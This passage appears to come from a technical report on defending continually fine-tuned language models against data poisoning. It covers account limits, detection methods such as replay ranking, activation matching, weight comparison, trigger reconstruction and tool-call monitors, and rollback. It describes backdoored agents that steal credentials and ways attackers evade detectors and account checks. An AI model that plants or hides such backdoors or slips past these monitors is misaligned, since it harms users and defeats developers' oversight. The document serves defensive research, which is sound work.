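They acknowledge that many of these measures slow developers down, and they don't expect market incentives to be enough. They want the US government to fund exercises in which specialists try to poison frontier models, and to support research on detection. They also call for voluntary standards on provenance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a center where companies and security agencies share information about attacks.

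### Limits per account and per source

If an attack needs 250 examples and the developer accepts at most five from each account, the attacker needs 50 accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) uses the same reasoning for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. If an attack takes *N* actions and each account allows *m*, the cost of the accounts is

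$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil \times c_{\text{account}}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The number of accounts depends heavily on how many examples the attack needs:

| Examples needed | Limit of 1 per account | Limit of 5 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| 250 | 250 | 50 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

Hilel and colleagues imagined a single user whose false-news attack took 250 to 1,000 ratings. A limit of five ratings per account would have forced that user to obtain 50 to 200 accounts.

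That helps only if accounts are hard to get. At $3 each, 50 would cost $150. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. At five records each, that many accounts could supply 120,000 examples in a poisoning attack. A developer can raise the price of an account by requiring a phone number or payment card, and can also look for accounts that behave alike. The leaderboard study found that attackers could easily avoid one such check by imitating normal voting, and concluded that defenses can make an attack expensive but can't stop someone with enough resources.

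Requiring agreement among dissimilar users doesn't fully prevent manipulation. Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to posts, displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (*Gaming Consensus*, 2026) showed in simulations that coordinated accounts can fake this agreement. Fewer than ten ratings were enough to move as many as 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold for display. X has since added protections.

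The 50-account figure also assumes that the limit covers the whole attack. If the limit resets with every update, one account can supply all 250 records by contributing five to each of 50 updates. A lifetime limit would prevent this but would also discard most of the heaviest users' data.

Finally, the figure assumes that the poison comes from accounts the attacker controls. If 250 honest programmers paste the same poisoned passage from a help page into their sessions, or their agents open that page, each account contributes only one record, so a limit of five records per account never applies. The developer would need a second limit on records that share a web page or a long passage of text. An attacker can get around that limit by rewording the passage and spreading it over many sites. A strict version would also exclude popular, legitimate documentation.

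### Smaller steps, less data and delay

A lower learning rate increases the number of examples an attack needs, from 20 to 90 in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments by Souly and colleagues. With five records per account, the attacker would need 18 accounts instead of 4.

Smaller steps also slow learning from honest users, because the optimizer applies the same step size to every example. They favor the developer only when honest users supply more examples of a lesson than the model needs to learn it. The model will still learn a correction that thousands of users make, while an attacker with few accounts may not supply enough examples to succeed. But a lesson that only one small team can teach is as hard for the model to learn as the attack.

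Training on less data has a similar effect. If a developer trains on a random 1% of the records, the sample will include, on average, two or three of an attacker's 250. The developer also loses 99% of the honest records, which is acceptable for common tasks but not for rare ones.

A developer can also wait before training on new records. During a 30-day delay, the developer might ban a fraudulent account, a website might remove a malicious page, or users might report a problem. The delay also slows an attacker's experiments, because each attempt takes a month instead of a few hours.

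No published experiment appears to have tested a waiting period for new accounts on a language model. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, makes new accounts wait before they gain influence but calls this "a weak barrier for patient adversaries". An attacker could create accounts months ahead and use them normally until the attack.

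Delay also conflicts with on-policy training, which Cursor used for Composer. If a developer updated the model every five hours, as Cursor did, a 30-day delay would mean training on answers from a version more than 140 updates old.

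## Testing an updated model for conditional changes

Screening will let some poison through, so a developer also has to test what the model learned from each update. A backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes average test results. A better test is to look for a large change on a few inputs, and the hard part is finding those inputs.

### Replaying the update's own prompts

The training data is a good place to look first for a trigger. If the model learned a backdoor from poisoned records, the prompts in those records usually contain the trigger, even when no public test set does. The developer can run the training prompts through both the updated model and the vetted checkpoint and rank them by how much the two models' outputs differ.

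For each prompt *x*, the updated model writes an answer *y*, and the developer computes

$$d(x) = \ln \frac{P_{\text{updated}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{vetted}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of this value over many answers to the same prompt is the KL divergence. A single answer gives a noisy estimate, but it is enough if the planted response appears almost every time.

Suppose 250 of an update's 100,000 prompts are poisoned. A random sample of 10,000 will contain about 25 of them. If the backdoor causes a divergence of 20.7 nats on each, as in the earlier example, they will raise the average by only about 0.05 nats, no more than the standard error. But they should be near the top of the ranking. Suppose the divergence on clean prompts again has a mean of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 5, and is log-normally distributed, as quantities with a few very large values often are. About 90 clean prompts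 would then also exceed 20.7 nats, so about one in five of the top 115 prompts would be poisoned, compared with one in 400 in the whole sample.

This is a calculation, and no published study appears to have tested it on a stream of updates. The results would depend heavily on how harmless learning affects the ranking. For example, when users start working with a new programming library, its commands are missing from the vetted checkpoint's training data. The checkpoint gives them tiny probabilities, so prompts about the library could rank as high as the poisoned ones. Grouping similar prompts would make the list easier to read, because poisoned prompts share a trigger and a behavior, but the library prompts would form a group too, and someone would still have to decide which changes are legitimate.

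Poisoned examples are much harder to find when an update contains more clean data, although the extra data may hardly affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs. With 250 poisoned prompts among ten million, about 90,000 clean prompts would exceed 20.7 nats under the same assumptions, or about 360 for every poisoned one.

On-policy training also weakens the test because it limits how unlikely a planted answer can be under the vetted checkpoint. If that checkpoint already gave the answer once in 100 attempts, the divergence on that prompt would be only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even if training made the answer certain. Nearly a thousand clean prompts in the sample of 10,000 would have a higher divergence than that.

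An attacker who spreads 250 records over fifty updates puts only five in each. The developer would then have to keep the prompts from all fifty updates and compare the latest model with the vetted checkpoint.

Replaying the training prompts could miss the backdoor planted by Clarke and colleagues' number lists, because those prompts called for more numbers, while the German appeared in answers to ordinary requests. To find such a backdoor, a developer could take names and other recurring features from the training prompts and insert them into unrelated prompts.

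### Filtering out ordinary changes

The closest experiment to this ranking comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They compared activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt, instead of output probabilities. They took a clean public model and fine-tuned it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. The resulting copy learns what the suspect does on ordinary prompts, but it never sees the trigger and so has no reason to learn the backdoor. The score for a new prompt is the difference that remains, summed over the model's layers ℓ:

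$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here *h* is the vector of activations at the end of the prompt, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly on everyday subjects. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts simply about Harry Potter ranked first, at about six standard deviations above normal, while obsessive prompts about other fictional franchises scored 2.7. A developer who had never thought of the trigger could have worked it out from the ranking.

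In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored about seven or more standard deviations above normal. A developer wouldn't have those prompts, so the groups of prompts close to the triggers are a more realistic test. The researchers included a few of these groups because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones.

Arbitrary strings have no related subjects that could reveal them. The forum post *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes two Llama 2 models that comply with any harmful request after such a string. The method couldn't find the string, but requests about subjects such as explosives and cyberattacks were the top-scoring groups. Some of that difference may be unrelated to the backdoor, since the reference model had gone through separate safety training. This should be less of a problem in continual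 fine-tuning, where the updated model is trained from the vetted checkpoint.

An attacker who controls the training can partly evade the method by penalizing differences from the clean model. In one such run, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion sacrifices the backdoor, but a 48% success rate might be enough for an attacker stealing credentials.

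When a model is continually fine-tuned, the developer could fine-tune a copy of the vetted checkpoint to imitate the updated model on trusted prompts, then compare the two. This would remove the differences that those prompts cover, including much of the harmless learning. Differences in knowledge about niche subjects would remain, so people would still have to read the results. The trusted prompts must not contain the trigger, or the copy may learn the backdoor too.

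### Reading the difference between two sets of weights

A developer who has both models can also compare their weights without any test prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to turn the comparison into a list of words. For each matrix that writes into a layer's output, they subtracted the old weights from the new ones and split the difference into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

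Each *v* is a pattern of internal activity that fine-tuning made the matrix respond to, *u* is what the matrix now adds in response, and σ is the strength of the change. They kept the four strongest directions from each matrix. They then used a "lens", which estimates how a change at one layer affects the final output, to turn each *u* into a ranking of the vocabulary, and merged the rankings from different layers into one list.

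For the backdoor that brought up whales after a rare tag, "whale" ranked first, followed mostly by words such as "the" and "for". Petrowitsch and colleagues tested six models, which covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways. They also tested a version of each model that they had trained to hide from comparisons on ordinary text. The best method ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of these 12 cases. In the other case, a backdoor that criticized a public figure, the first telling word ranked 20th. The researchers chose the telling words beforehand to score the methods, but an auditor would have to spot them in the list.

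The test for false alarms used control models trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, words about the behavior ranked high only in the backdoored model. For the fifth, which made the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words also ranked high in the control. In the LoRA version, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method had detected training on refusals rather than the backdoor.

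A related method looks for the trigger in the matrices that read a layer's input. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked that word high in the controls. The developer would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts to see whether it changes the answers.

The weight comparison failed when the researchers reordered the model's internal units or trained only the matrices that read input. A comparison of the two models' outputs still ranked "whale" first in both cases, so an auditor who runs both comparisons is harder to fool. In continual fine-tuning, the developer chooses how training changes the weights, so mainly insiders could use these methods to hide a change.

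The more serious problem is dilution. Poison made up at least 20% of the training data in these experiments. In a large update, the strongest directions would mostly reflect legitimate learning, and the four that the method keeps might not include a backdoor. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead compares the two models one neuron at a time. It reports that this helps auditors find hidden behaviors in models with planted backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits from subliminal learning.

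### Reconstructing the trigger

A method from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, needs only the suspect model. It relies on memorization, since their backdoored models could reproduce poisoned training examples, often more accurately than clean ones. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
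2. Look for pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts.
4. Check whether any of the ten most suspicious pieces changes the model's answers substantially.

The third step combines three signals. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score of a candidate *x* was roughly

$$L(x) = 0.2\,A + 0.6\,H + 0.2\,B$$

where *A* is how much attention the model pays to the candidate while reading the rest of the prompt, *H* is how varied its next words are, and *B* is a scaled log-probability of its usual answer. A real trigger should lower all three, because the model ignores the question and moves toward one planted response.

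The scan detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted sentence and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The recovered trigger didn't have to be exact. In the smallest models, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

These are strong results for fixed phrases, but half of the training data was poisoned, which probably encouraged memorization. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization when they tried the scan on one of their own backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only the extraction step, and no trigger word ranked above about 2,950th among 72,558. The scan also has no obvious way to find a topic used as a trigger, since a topic isn't a recurring piece of text. The final check also has to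 suit the kind of behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one check for repeated sentences and another for insecure code.

Knowing the behavior isn't enough to find a topic trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known behavior to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which compares detection methods on a range of attacks, reports that some could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A reliable warning would still be useful to a developer who can restore an earlier checkpoint.

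### Checking what an agent does

An agent's actions are easier to check than its weights. Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect their credential-stealing agents, and the most practical was a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier screens every call in about 4 milliseconds. If it rates a call as critical, a language model checks the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the call.

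On 10,007 calls, the recommended two-stage version caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. At the 1.73% rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would get three or four false alarms. Adding the second stage brought the average delay to 520 milliseconds per call.

Every malicious call carried the same upload command, so the 100% figure shows only that the monitor detected one theft in many different conversations. It is encouraging that this command wasn't in the classifier's training data, but the researchers didn't test subtler actions, such as a small change to a legitimate file.

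In the main tests, the poisoned agents never mentioned the upload in their replies, whereas the original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when the same call appeared in its history. The monitor therefore has to check the calls themselves, and a replay test for agents has to compare actions as well as text.

The second method samples the model's answers to ordinary prompts at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. At temperature *T*, the model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. With only two possible actions, a temperature of 2 raises a probability of 0.01% to about 1%. At that temperature, the poisoned agents made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, while the clean version never made it in 12,000 trials at several temperatures. The researchers searched for a command they already knew. They suggest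 that the classifier could recognize unfamiliar ones, but haven't tested this.

The third method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. By the researchers' measure, the weights of poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from their starting point as those of clean models. A developer with a contaminated data stream can't easily train the clean model, because that requires knowing which records to leave out. The fourth method, a set of safety and factuality benchmarks, did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

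Another monitor, by Zhong and Raghunathan, checks the model's inputs. It takes the main directions of a weight change, records how strongly ordinary prompts activate them, and flags live prompts that fall outside the usual range. In their tests, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. Like the tool-call monitor, it works without anyone guessing the trigger, but it can react only when the trigger appears in real use.

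### Detecting a backdoor is different from switching it off

In a 2024 post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic described a probe that reads a backdoored model's activations and predicts when it is about to misbehave. The probe measures how far the activations point in a particular direction. If that direction carries the backdoor, pushing the activations the other way might switch it off. This is called steering, and it replaces the activations *h* with

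$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where *v* is the direction and α is the strength of the push.

In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. The direction they built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for it. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

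This doesn't show that the probe fails as a detector, because a signal can reveal a behavior without causing it. In models that switch from English to French or German, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language of the answer. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch. There is also reason for caution about the original detector, because Anthropic suspected that its method of inserting the backdoors had made the signal unusually clear.

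### Which tests fit a five-hour cycle

No published study has tested any of these methods on a stream of live updates, so the costs below are estimates based on the steps each method involves.

| Method | Access | Needs the trigger? | Cost per update | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and ranking | Update prompts, both models' probabilities | Only somewhere in the prompts | Thousands of answers, scored by both models | Calculation only |
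| Activation matching | Both models' activations, trusted prompts | No, but needs related prompts | A short fine-tuning run | Eight backdoored models; weak for arbitrary strings |
| Weight comparison | Both models' weights | No | Matrix calculations; the lens is reusable | Telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, with at least 20% poison |
| Trigger reconstruction | Suspect's weights | No | 510 outputs, then tests of candidates | Found 41 of 47 backdoored models; no false alarms on 13 clean ones |
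| High-temperature sampling | Suspect model, a way to recognize the behavior | No | Thousands of answers | 2% to 4% against zero, for one malicious command |
| Tool-call monitor | Tool calls | Only in live use | None; about half a second per call | Caught every call, for one malicious command |
| Live-input monitor | Both models' weights, live activations | Only in live use | Matrix calculations and calibration | Stopped up to 100% of triggered requests |
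| Steering | Suspect's activations | Yes, for the better direction | Small once the direction exists | Published direction no better than random |

The tool-call monitor can run all the time, and replay could probably run after every update. At 500 tokens each, 10,000 answers total five million tokens, far fewer than the billions Cursor collected per cycle. Weight comparison and high-temperature sampling should also be fast enough for that, although nobody has published their running times on models of commercial size. Trigger reconstruction needs no training, but it would have to test candidate triggers against several kinds of behavior.

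Activation matching is probably too slow to run on every update. It would make more sense to run it before the developer approves a new vetted checkpoint, because later comparisons against that checkpoint would not reveal a backdoor it already contained.

False alarms may limit the schedule more than computing time does. A model updated every five hours goes through 144 updates in 30 days. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean checkpoints would raise about seven false alarms in that time, and each would require an investigation or delay a release.

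### Rolling back

When a test finds a backdoor, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint. The vetted checkpoint is the safest choice, but if it is 30 days old, restoring it discards a month of learning. The developer would rather find and restore the last checkpoint without the backdoor.

If the trigger is known and the behavior persists once the model has learned it, a binary search finds the first bad checkpoint among 144 in at most eight tests, because each test halves the number of candidates and 144 lies between 2⁷ and 2⁸. Suppose the first bad checkpoint is number 101. The developer tests checkpoint 72 and finds it clean, so the first bad one comes later. Checkpoint 108 is bad, which leaves 73 to 108. Testing 90, 99, 104, 102, 101 and 100 then narrows the search to 101.

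A backdoor may not work every time, so testing for it takes many prompts containing the trigger. If it works 10% of the time, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If it works 1% of the time, reaching the same chance takes 459 attempts. When the success rate rises slowly during training, there may be no clear first bad checkpoint, so the developer has to decide what rate counts as bad.

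The search can go wrong if the behavior fades and returns, as it did in one of Cui and colleagues' models. Suppose a backdoor appears in version 40, is too weak to detect from 60 to 90, and reappears in 91. Version 72 tests clean, so the developer rules out everything before it, and the search ends at 91. The developer then restores version 90, which may still contain most of what produced the backdoor.

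Testing every checkpoint avoids this mistake. With a known trigger and 200 prompts per checkpoint, it takes only 28,800 answers, so there is little reason to rely on binary search alone. Binary search is more useful when each test takes a lot of compute, such as a fine-tuning run for activation matching. But in those cases the trigger is unknown and a clean result is less reliable, and one missed detection sends the search in the wrong direction.

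Even a correct search finds the first checkpoint where the behavior is visible, which may come well after the first poisoned update. If an attacker added five records to each of fifty updates, checkpoint 100 could look clean even though the model had already been trained on forty of those updates. If the developer knows which records were poisoned, it is safer to restore a checkpoint from before the model was trained on any of them.

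Going back from checkpoint 144 to checkpoint 100 discards 44 updates, or about nine days of learning. The developer can recover some of it by retraining on the records that don't look suspicious. This is straightforward for supervised examples but harder for on-policy training, because later checkpoints generated the answers in the records and the restored model might never produce them. Some of what honest users taught the model would be lost until they teach it again.

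Rollback also can't undo actions the backdoored model has already taken, such as leaking a password. And unless the developer finds the accounts or web pages that supplied the poisoned data, the restored model could learn the same behavior again in the next few updates.
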